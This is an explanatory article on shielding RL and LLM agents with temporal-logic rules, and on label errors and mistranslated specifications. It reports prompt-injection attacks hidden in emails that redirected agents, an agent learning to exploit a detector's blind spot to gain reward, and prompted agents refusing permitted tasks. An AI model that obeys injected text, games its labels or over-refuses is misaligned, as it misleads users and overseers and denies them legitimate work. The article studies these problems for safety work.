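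| Location | Where the robot can go next |
|---|---|
| Mailroom | corridor |
| Corridor | mailroom, back passage or ramp |
| Back passage | corridor or lab |
| Lab | back passage |
| Ramp | top of the stairs (the robot cannot stop or turn round) |
| Top of the stairs | lab, or the stairwell if it slips |
| Stairwell | nowhere |

In the first four locations, the robot can also wait. The algorithm for solving the game starts with every location except the stairwell. Each pass removes the locations where every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and the algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing. The first pass removes the top of the stairs, because the only move from there may end in the stairwell. The second pass removes the ramp, because it leads only to the top of the stairs. The third pass removes nothing, because the robot can wait in any of the four remaining locations.

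The finished shield blocks only one action, going from the corridor onto the ramp. A simpler monitor that checked only for the stairwell would react at the top of the stairs, which is too late.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two places to put the shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which requires a learning algorithm that can work with such lists. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a dangerous choice with a safe one. This works with any algorithm but can distort learning. For example, if the robot chooses the ramp but the shield sends it down the passage, and the algorithm credits the resulting reward to "ramp", the robot learns that the ramp is a good choice.

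The guarantee holds from the first training step, whether the policy is a neural network or a table, because the shield checks actions rather than weights. It requires both an abstraction that includes every move that can happen and labels that correctly identify where the robot is.

### Why blocking is not enough for "eventually"

If a run violates a safety formula, some particular step made the violation unavoidable, and the shield can block the action that led to it. A violation of "eventually reach the lab" has no such step, because no finite run violates the formula. The robot can still reach the lab after waiting one more step in the corridor, so the shield never blocks waiting, yet a robot that waits forever violates the formula. The mail robot's shield therefore enforces only G ¬s, and the robot still has to learn to patrol from rewards.

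A shield can even make the patrol impossible. If someone locked the back passage, the ramp would be the only way to the lab, and the shield would still block it. The robot would stay safe but never satisfy GF l.

A deadline turns the requirement into a safety formula. Suppose the robot must reach the lab within 20 steps, and the safe route from the corridor takes five. The shield can let the robot wander while enough steps remain to reach the lab, then block every move except those along the route. This ensures a visit, but only because the shield's model already contains a route, so the shield is effectively the controller for the last five steps.

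### Allowing some risk

Like any worst-case constraint, the strict shield rules out every route with a chance of slipping, however small. Probabilistic shields use the transition probabilities to permit small risks. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the ones with the lowest risk. Setting δ to 0 gives the strict shield.

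If the robot slips at the top of the stairs with probability 0.01, the ramp has a risk of 0.01, because once the robot reaches the lab it could use the passage from then on. A threshold of 0.05 therefore permits the ramp. But the shield applies the same test in every later round, so it also permits a robot to take the ramp every time, and that robot almost surely falls eventually. A threshold on each decision does not keep the risk of the whole run below that threshold.

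In one experiment, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, where it slipped with probability 0.1. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept it further from the edge, and it fell into the lava only a few times during training. An agent without a shield also learned to collect a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

Shielding can also speed up learning. In a second experiment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield used a threshold of 0 and assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible moves for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal because it did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. The unshielded agent kept getting caught and earned little reward.

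The hard part is writing the model. The researchers' software produces it automatically for the grid worlds in these experiments, but in other environments somebody has to write it by hand. The software also lists every state individually, so it can only handle small models.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

A designer rarely knows the exact probability of a slip. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate an interval for each transition probability from samples. They then build the shield as if an opponent picked the worst value in every interval.

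The shield also fixes the problem of repeated risks by keeping a risk budget for the whole run. The budget starts at p, the highest acceptable probability of ever violating the formula. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible next state. A violation counts as a budget of 1, and every state must get at least the worst-case risk from there under the safest policy. The shield permits the choice only if the expected new budget, under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the current one.

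With p = 0.05 and a known slip probability of 0.01, the budget after one successful trip over the ramp is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.040. The robot can take the ramp five times, and then a sixth time with a probability of about 0.10. After that, it has to use the passage forever.

Uncertainty about the slip probability reduces the number of trips the shield can allow. If the robot slipped once in 100 samples, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slip probability runs from 0.0003 to 0.054. The shield must use the upper end, which exceeds the budget, so it cannot allow even one trip with probability 1. With 100 slips in 10,000 samples, the upper end is about 0.012 and the robot may take the ramp four times.

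Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits satisfies the safety formula with probability at least 1 − p, as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals, which they do with a confidence the designer chooses. They also prove that the best permitted policy comes close to the best safe policy as the intervals narrow. For this second result, the safest policy must have a worst-case risk strictly below p, and it must be possible to reconstruct what really happened from the abstraction's history. An abstraction that merges two corridors in which the best policy would behave differently fails the latter condition.

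The agent also needs to sample every action in every abstract state, which in practice requires a simulator. Samples alone cannot rule out an unintended transition, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have.

The experiments used two versions of each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world and a Pacman game. Shields built from intervals met the required probability whenever the researchers could build one. On a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield was possible. Shields built from single best estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety requirement with few samples. The measurements are coarse because each evaluation used only 15 episodes.

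### Learning the model on the job

If there is no simulator, collecting the samples is dangerous. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore build the shield while the agent learns. The designer supplies the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent records every transition it experiences, and after every 1,000 episodes the program updates its intervals for the probabilities and computes a new shield. By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95.

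A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. Suppose an action's risk is known only to lie between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A shield that assumes the worst blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the interval never narrows, even if the true risk is below the limit. An optimistic shield would assume 10 per cent and permit the action.

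Brorholt and colleagues let the agent bypass the shield on 5 per cent of steps. On those steps it takes a random action from the full set, including actions that the shield would block. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, agents in two of the five test environments failed to find better routes.

In most of the environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Violations remained even at the end of training. These are the shares of unsafe episodes under the final policies, averaged over 100 repetitions:

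| Environment | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 8.3% |
| Passing a predator | 4.5% |
| Crossing ground with sinkholes | 3.6% |
| Choosing between two roads | 0.0% |
| Flying near a gravity well | 3.9% |

In four of the five environments, a thousand further episodes would therefore contain between 36 and 83 unsafe ones. The paper proves no safety theorem for the whole procedure that would rule this out. Agents without a shield did far worse in two environments. On the roads, 40 per cent of their episodes were unsafe, and near the gravity well, 99 per cent were. But the shielded agents earned less reward. Near the gravity well, agents with the adaptive shield earned 8.3, compared with 19.9 for those whose shield used the true probabilities and 30.4 for those with no shield.

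More caution did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the agent soon found a mediocre route and collected plenty of data on it. The data narrowed the agent's intervals for that route, making it look safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent there.

The shield's horizon also affects safety. The agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding one is dangerous. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

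### Shielding without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also needs no graph and addresses constrained MDPs. The agent learns a main policy, a backup policy trained to minimize cost, and a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. The shield mixes the main policy with the backup action whenever the estimated cost would exceed the remaining budget.

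In the earlier example, the robot's shortcut through a meeting room had a cost of 1 and the limit was 0.3 per delivery. A strict shield with this limit would block the shortcut completely and lose all the reward. If the main policy always chooses the shortcut, ProSh replaces it with the corridor 70 per cent of the time, which is the best policy within the limit. But if the critic underestimates the shortcut's cost as 0.5, the shield can let the robot take it 60 per cent of the time, and the true expected cost is 0.6, twice the limit.

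The theorem states how much such errors can matter. If the critic's largest error over all states and actions is Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

This holds throughout training if the initial budget covers the estimated cost of the safest behaviour. With a budget of 10, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 30. The critic is least accurate at the beginning of training, when Δ may be very large, and the agent cannot measure Δ. The bound approaches the budget only as the critic becomes accurate everywhere, including in dangerous states that a safe agent seldom visits. The proof that shielding does not reduce reward in the limit covers only deterministic environments.

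Experiments on six simulated robot tasks, each with three random seeds, went better than one might expect from the bound. In two tasks with a speed limit, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. In two others, the robot had to circle without leaving an area, and it did so after a short initial period. In the last two, the robot had to reach a goal past hazards. Average costs there were near or below the limit, though some runs exceeded it. Two competing methods earned more reward on these goal tasks but violated the constraint. Only one competitor was more consistently safe on them, and it earned almost no reward.

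### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, such as one that opens a customer's order or issues a refund. The agent may not be learning while it works, but its next action is hard to predict and some actions are irreversible, so researchers have put shields between the model and its tools. The shields' formulas constrain the order of calls, for instance by requiring the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order.

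*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, Agent-C. A developer writes rules in a small language with operators such as "before" and "after". The rule about orders also requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to the identified customer. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether a session that starts with the calls so far and the new one could still satisfy the rules. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. It can regenerate the call from the faulty part onward with open-weight models, but has to request the whole call again with commercial ones.

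They prove that if the calls so far comply with the rules, any call that Agent-C lets through keeps them compliant. The theorem assumes that no other program changes the database in the meantime. The tests used simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks without a rule violation, and success is the share that the agent completed without one:

| Model and domain | Conformance, no rules enforced | Conformance, Agent-C | Success, no rules enforced | Success, Agent-C |
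|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

The theorem predicts the 100 per cent scores, because conformance is measured against the same policies that the developers turned into rules. The scores show that the software works as intended, but the rules may not cover everything that could go wrong. Some of the gain in success may also come from how success is defined, because a task that an unrestricted agent finished by breaking a rule counts as a failure.

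A separate test used 17 malicious requests in each domain and a hand-made list of harmful actions. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out five of the 17 without Agent-C and none with it. In one of them, a customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one used to pay. The checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write their rules in LTLf and check them with finite automata. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. If a contract requires approval before a refund and the agent skips the approval, the system blocks the refund and returns a message naming the missing call, so the agent can correct itself.

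"Eventually" causes the same difficulty here as for the mail robot. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation after every refund, no single call breaks the rule. The system can only remind the agent of unfinished duties when the session is about to end, and record a violation if it still does not act. The system can enforce a stricter rule, that the confirmation must be the next action, by blocking all other actions.

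They tested the system, ContrAgent, on standard operating procedures from seven domains, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as guard | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

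Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With more than nine constraints, its success rate fell to 18 per cent. With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked only 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent, because its checks do not depend on the model, but its success rate fell to 68 per cent.

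Here the benchmark determines which tasks are forbidden, so the result is more informative than a conformance score. The benchmark also reveals gaps in the rules. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from 23 models, their contracts caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe sessions. They attribute almost all the misses to missing rules rather than to errors in reading the calls.

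Some harms never appear in a tool call. In another test, attackers hid instructions in emails and other text that the agent would read. Contracts that blocked calls to suspicious recipients would have reduced the attackers' success rate across 22 models from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious call, and in some of these the attack only changed what the agent told the user. The contracts also used the benchmark's information about which recipients were legitimate. A company would have to supply that information itself.

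Breaking a written rule need not be harmful either. On a third benchmark, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. When attempts that broke a rule no longer counted as successes, the figure was 0 per cent in every domain. The main reason was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which the agent broke in at least 97 per cent of its successful sessions. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59, 26 and 19 per cent.

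## What happens when the agent misjudges which propositions are true?

Every guarantee about a formula, like a shield, depends on correct labels. A proof that the robot satisfies G ¬s with probability 0.99 shows only that the label s stays absent with probability 0.99. Most of the experiments so far took their labels from a simulator, but a real robot's detector, usually a neural network that processes camera images, makes mistakes.

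### One wrong label

Suppose the mail robot's detector misses the stairwell on 1 per cent of visits, independently. When this happens, the automaton reads ∅ instead of {s} and stays in, for example, "waiting for l" when it should have moved to "violated". It can correct the mistake only if the robot enters the stairwell again. The effect averaged over runs is small. If a policy enters the stairwell once in 5 per cent of its runs, the automaton records a violation in 4.95 per cent of runs.

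False alarms do more damage because the "violated" state has no exit, so a single spurious s leaves the run there for good. If the detector wrongly reports the stairwell in one step out of a thousand, 63 per cent of safe 1,000-step runs end in "violated". On an infinite run, a false alarm eventually occurs with probability 1, so every policy has a recorded satisfaction probability of 0.

Spurious labels can also make a failure look like a success. In the reward machine for delivering mail, a false m in the corridor moves the machine from "no mail" to "carrying". The robot drives to the lab without any mail and still earns the reward of 1, because no transition leads from "carrying" back to "no mail". The patrol formula is even easier to satisfy by accident. A robot that parks in the lab violates GF m. But if the detector wrongly reports the mailroom in one step out of a thousand, the recorded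 trace contains m infinitely often with probability 1, and the parked robot gets the same perfect score as one that patrols.

### Errors that an agent can seek out

The 1 per cent miss rate is an average over test visits, but a learning agent chooses its own visits. Suppose the quickest way to the lab crosses the stairwell, and the detector always works at the stairwell's main door but never at its unlit side door. If one test visit in a hundred went through the side door, the measured miss rate would be 1 per cent.

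An agent rewarded according to the detector's labels learns by trial and error that trips through the main door are recorded as "violated" and trips through the side door are not, so it uses the side door on every trip. The miss rate rises from 1 to 100 per cent, and the recorded satisfaction probability is 1 while the true one is 0. A shield that relies on the same labels would let the robot through. Better training would only make the agent find the side door more reliably.

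### Estimating the machine state

Li, Chen and colleagues studied a milder case in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). Their agents received the true rewards during training, so they could not earn extra reward from a detector's mistakes. But the agents never saw the true labels and had to estimate the reward machine's state with a noisy model.

The naive method treats the model's best guess as fact. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The model gives one nearby cell a 60 per cent chance of holding gold, although the cell actually holds pyrite. The naive agent typically dug there, assumed it had gold and went straight to the depot.

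A second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step as if each label were fresh evidence. If the model gives a cell a 30 per cent chance of gold, the agent's belief that it has gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 51 per cent after two digs and 97 per cent after ten. The cell either holds gold or doesn't, so digging there again changes nothing, but the agent dug repeatedly in the same place.

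The naive method and independent updating fail on different tasks. In a driving task, the agent had to collect a package beyond a traffic light, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faced forward, so it could not see the light when reversing. The light was usually not red, so the naive agent guessed that it had done nothing wrong, and it often reversed through red lights. The agent with independent updating waited for green. In a cleaning task, each of three chores had a one in three chance of being done at the start, which the agent could check only by entering the kitchen. Independent updating raised the agent's belief that each chore was done to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98 per cent after ten, so the agent wandered outside and never cleaned. The naive agent assumed that no chores were done, so it went in and did them.

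The third method trains a recurrent neural network to predict the machine state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated observations of one place are not independent. It performed nearly as well as an agent given the true labels in all four test environments. However, the network was trained on 2,000 episodes per environment that included the true labels and machine states, and each new task requires a new network. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare for the network to learn. For the mail robot, entering the stairwell would probably be one of them.

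In the fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The labels were least certain near the distance at which a touch starts to count, yet all three methods learned good policies, apparently because the car drove closer. Optimisation can lead an agent towards places where its labels are reliable when the rewards are true, but when the rewards are computed from the labels, it can lead the agent to places where wrong labels produce reward.

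### Learning the machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes Prob-IRM, a method that infers a reward machine from noisy labels while the agent learns to use it. It needs neither true labels nor a hand-written machine. Corazza and colleagues dealt with noisy rewards instead of noisy labels.

How far the agent should trust a sensor reading depends on how often the proposition is true, as well as on the sensor's accuracy. In a grid of 108 cells, two have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not a cell has one. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the grid, the sensor would report coffee correctly 198 times and wrongly 106 times, so only 65 per cent of its coffee reports would be right. The same problem affects any proposition that is rarely true,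 and dangerous events are often rare.

Prob-IRM then samples ten definite traces from each noisy one and searches for a machine that fits them. The search penalizes each trace the machine does not fit and each rule added to the machine, so a few sensor errors do not force the machine to grow. The agent uses independent updating to maintain a belief over the machine's states.

The method assumes that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own sensor. It also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for instance because a person is watching. This second assumption is strong, since a robot with a faulty detector often lacks a reliable way to judge success.

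The main experiments covered three tasks in the office grid and three with moving coloured balls. Only the sensor for the first required event was noisy (or the first two, where the order was free), and the probability that a positive reading was correct was set to 100, 90 or 80 per cent. Even 80 per cent can correspond to a low overall error rate, about one reading in 200 when two of the 108 cells contain coffee machines.

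Prob-IRM generally matched agents that had a correct hand-written machine, though it took longer to learn. It fell behind them on the hardest office task, which requires visiting four places in order, when sensor accuracy was 80 per cent. An older method that does not account for noise solved the office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones. With all sensors at 80 per cent accuracy, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to drop at four and collapsed at five. If each reading is right with probability 0.8, three in a row are all correct 51 per cent of the time and five in a row only 33 per cent, so the method has few error-free examples to learn from.

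When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the inferred machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, small chances of a false "coffee" and a false "office" added up until the program treated the task as finished and ended the episode early. These chances added up more slowly with the inferred machine. A machine that is correct for true labels may therefore not be the best one for noisy labels.

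Treating each reading as independent still overcounts the evidence. If the robot reaches the coffee machine and pushes against the wall there, each repeated reading raises its belief that it has coffee, from 65 to 88 and then 96 per cent. Parac and colleagues compute the robot's reward from this belief, so pushing against the wall increases the reward it receives on reaching the office. They report that this had little effect in their experiments, but that may not hold for a camera that misreads the same place in the same way every time.

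### Formulas over raw observations

Another approach removes the labelling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) let the reward machine's transitions test the observation directly. A transition might apply when 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are the robot's coordinates. In another task, a car must climb the hill on its right, return to the valley and nearly stop, then climb the hill on its left. The transitions for this task test inequalities on the car's position and velocity.

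If the designer supplies the machine, the tabular algorithm converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. In tests, it gave the same results as the corresponding method for ordinary reward machines with correct labels. A second algorithm infers the machine from rewards. The user provides only a template, such as "x and y lie in some box", and a solver finds the numbers. In a continuous office, the edges of one inferred box were off by at most about 0.002 of a cell's width. The neural network versions have no convergence guarantee and reached good but not optimal policies.

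Defining propositions as inequalities requires observations that already contain the relevant quantities. Coordinates and speeds qualify, but nobody can write a manageable set of inequalities over pixel values that identifies stairwells. A real robot also has to estimate its coordinates. If the estimate is half a metre off, the condition for the stairwell gives wrong results near the stairwell's edges. The error then comes from the positioning system instead of a detector, though engineers can at least measure it in metres.

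### Learning labels from rewards

An agent that observes images can try to learn from its rewards what the propositions look like. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) represents the automaton as matrices so that it can process the output of an image classifier. The classifier gives a probability for each symbol, the automaton turns these into predicted rewards, and training adjusts the classifier until the predictions match the rewards the agent received. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, the agent sees 64 × 64 pixel images and knows the automaton but not what its symbols look like. DeepDFA can also learn an automaton from data, but Umili and colleagues leave learning the automaton and the appearance of its symbols together to future work.

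Rewards may not provide enough information to determine the labels. In one example, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, and earns a reward only at the end. A successful run shows that the last image was one of the three, but not which one. Intermediate rewards for progress through the automaton narrow the possibilities but do not fully determine the label.

Some confusions cannot be resolved from a single task. The patrol formula GF m ∧ GF l means the same thing if m and l are swapped, so a classifier that mislabels the lab as the mailroom and the mailroom as the lab still predicts every reward correctly. The mistake appears only with a new formula that treats the rooms differently. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls such errors reasoning shortcuts and gives an algorithm that finds the ones a given formula cannot rule out. Training on many formulas should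 help, since a swap that leaves one unchanged will often alter another. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) learns the labelling function in this multi-task setting and reports that this reduces the problems caused by sparse rewards.

### What can be certified

A guarantee about labels implies a weaker guarantee about the world if label errors are rare enough. Let η be the probability that a run contains at least one wrong label. The probability that a run truly satisfies the specification is then at least the probability that its recorded labels satisfy it, minus η, even if the errors are correlated. Because η covers the whole run, keeping it below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one label in 100,000 if errors are independent.

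By the 3/N rule, a designer who checks every label in 300 runs and finds no error can conclude that η is below 1 per cent. But the designer can also see from those runs whether the robot ever entered the stairwell, which tests the policy directly. Checking the labels saves work only if the result carries over to other formulas or policies. A new policy may visit different places, as the side door shows, so the designer would have to repeat the check after retraining.

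Only missed labels threaten the guarantee for a safety clause, so the designer can set the detector to report the stairwell at the slightest sign of it and accept more false alarms. False detections are the danger for the patrol clauses, because a false report of m counts as a visit.

A mathematical proof that the network recognises every stairwell would need a formal definition of what stairwells look like in pixels. Designers train a network because they cannot write that definition.

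### Finding and fixing a wrong label

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that a wrong label is still easier to find and fix than a wrong reward. A person can tell from an image whether the robot is in the stairwell, but not whether the reward should have been 0.37. Engineers can also trace errors to individual propositions. In one test, Parac and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each proposition and scored them on a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections. The coffee classifier averaged 0.94, the office classifier 0.72, and the classifier for decorations, which the agent must never touch, only 0.59. An engineer could see from these scores which classifier to improve, and could do so without changing the formula.

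This reply is convincing for propositions like "in the stairwell", but less so for ones like "the pedestrian intends to cross", where two people may disagree about the same image. It also depends on somebody checking the images, because an error that favours the agent raises the recorded success rate and so can't be recognised as an error from the training curves. The check has to use images from the trained policy's own runs and a judge other than the detector. If the robot spends one step in a thousand in the unlit part of the stairwell, a person who looks at 3,000 randomly chosen images has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it there at least once.

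## Can people or language models write the formula they mean?

Even with perfect labels, an agent pursues the formula somebody wrote, which may not be the one they meant. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such mistakes after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made an error while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed it.

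### How often people get it wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* reports a study with four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote translation questions and answered one another's. The later rounds reused the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings. The participants in round 3 were 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In round 4, students explained their reasoning aloud.

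| Round | Participants | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every round. The sentences were short, such as one about a red light being on in exactly one state.

These rates probably overstate how often people get a typical short sentence wrong, because the questions were chosen from ones that had caused trouble. Some of the wrong answers also fit a reasonable reading of the question. Round 2 had 18 of these, such as answers that took "the blue light will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off. The rate for researchers is rough because it is based on only 58 formulas, two from each person, of which about 16 were wrong. However, real specifications are longer than these sentences, and longer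 formulas leave more room for error.

### Common misconceptions

The most common writing error was a missing "always". Suppose the mail robot must go to the lab after every visit to the mailroom. The correct formula is G(m → F l), but many people would write m → F l, which only applies to the first step. The trace

∅, {m}, ∅, ∅, ∅, …

shows the difference. The robot starts in the corridor, so m is false at step 0 and the shorter formula is satisfied whatever happens next. The correct formula fails at step 1, because the robot visits the mailroom and never reaches the lab.

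A second misconception concerns "until". The formula ¬l U m keeps the robot out of the lab until it visits the mailroom, which it must eventually do. Many participants thought that such a formula allows the second event never to happen. They would call it satisfied on the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, …, where the robot stays in the corridor forever, but this trace violates the formula because m is never true. Half the students in round 2 and nine of the 11 in round 4 showed this misconception when translating into English. The operator they had in mind is "weak until", which one can write as (¬l U m) ∨ G ¬l.

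Other participants believed that the first condition has to stop when the second one starts. Let h mean "the headlight is on". The formula h U l requires the headlight to be on until the robot reaches the lab, and the trace

{h}, {h}, {h, l}, {h}, {h}, …

satisfies it. Someone with this "exclusive" reading would reject the trace, because the headlight is still on when the robot arrives. To require the headlight to go off on arrival, one has to write h U (l ∧ ¬h).

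Participants made both mistakes about "until" mainly when reading formulas or judging traces. Only two of the formulas they wrote showed the weak reading, and none showed the exclusive one. But Greenman and colleagues doubt that participants could use the operator properly, because participants misused it in other ways when writing.

Experts had trouble with "eventually" too. When asked to write a formula saying that something happens exactly once, some researchers wrote the equivalent of F(c ∧ X G ¬c), "eventually the robot is at the charger, and after that never again". A robot that charges only at steps 1 and 3 also satisfies this formula, because "eventually" can refer to the second visit. The correct version is ¬c U (c ∧ X G ¬c). Four of the researchers' answers wrongly assumed that "eventually" refers to the first visit, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published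 robotics paper.

Their own paper also wrongly describes (G r) U ¬r, where r means "the red light is on", as unsatisfiable. Any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies this formula, because "until" can be fulfilled immediately.

### Translation by language models

An alternative to writing error-prone LTL by hand is to state the task in English and have a language model translate it. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two large commercial models on three benchmarks that pair English instructions with reference formulas. A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both, so ¬F s is accepted where the reference is G ¬s. Spot can check this equivalence automatically.

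| Benchmark | Test pairs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Nested formulas | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Mine rover commands | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Each model had one run, and GPT-6 Astra used its low reasoning setting. The errands involve visiting places, carrying objects and taking photos. The rover commands combine up to three requirements from eleven known families, such as patrolling or staying out of an area. Schön and colleagues trained a much smaller model for these commands, with about 400 million parameters. It scored 95.4 per cent and runs on a Raspberry Pi.

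The middle benchmark is harder because its formulas were generated at random rather than written for a purpose. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) used Spot to generate the formulas, fixed rules to turn them into English, and language models to reword the results. A requirement such as G(m → (¬l U c)), "after visiting the mailroom, stay out of the lab until you have recharged", has one temporal operator inside another, while formulas in the benchmark have up to nine nested. Because no user had a goal in mind, a translator also can't use common sense to guess the intended formula.

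Bayat and colleagues hand-checked the sentences that none of their models translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3 per cent of the machine-made paraphrases as a result, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. A low score on such a benchmark can therefore partly reflect sentences that do not mean the same thing as their formulas.

### Which requirements fail

Bayat and colleagues tested five earlier models on their full collection of 5,900 pairs. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7 per cent correctly, followed by GPT-5.5 (62.8), GPT-5.4 (59.0), Mistral Medium (51.3) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (44.5).

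All five did worse as formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The best predictor of failure was the size of the smallest automaton found for the formula. When this size increased by one standard deviation and the other measures stayed the same, the odds of a correct translation fell by more than half. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. A short sentence can need a large automaton, and users can't tell this from reading it.

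Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six models to translate 15 requirements from software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right most often, in 83 per cent of its attempts, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview (81 per cent), Claude Opus 4.5 (75), Gemini 2.5 Flash (73), Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B (69) and GPT 5-mini (63).

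The two requirements most often mistranslated were short. One allows manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17 per cent of its translations were correct. The other lets the person who started a call talk while everyone else can only listen. Of its translations, 27 per cent were correct, and many of the rest covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. By contrast, every model always correctly translated a long requirement to keep retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, although the researchers had rated it hard. Its wording follows the structure of an "until" formula, whereas with permissions and exceptions the translator has to work out what is forbidden. With only 15 requirements, this pattern is suggestive at best, and newer models may handle these cases better.

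### What the available checks can catch

Several checks can be run on a formula before an agent trains on it. The first three need no human judgement.

| Check | Question | Example of a mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does the formula follow the grammar of LTL? | G(m → F l, with a bracket missing |
| Satisfiability | Can any trace satisfy it? | G ¬s ∧ F s, which contradicts itself |
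| Non-triviality | Can some traces satisfy it and others violate it? | G(m → F m), which is always true because "eventually" includes the present |
| Example traces | Does the user agree with the formula about these traces? | m → F l, if the user sees a trace with a later visit to the mailroom and none to the lab |
| Translation back into English | Does the sentence say what the user meant? | F l ("at some point") where the user wanted GF l ("again and again") |

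GPT 5-mini's translation of the override requirement passes the first three and is still wrong:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p).

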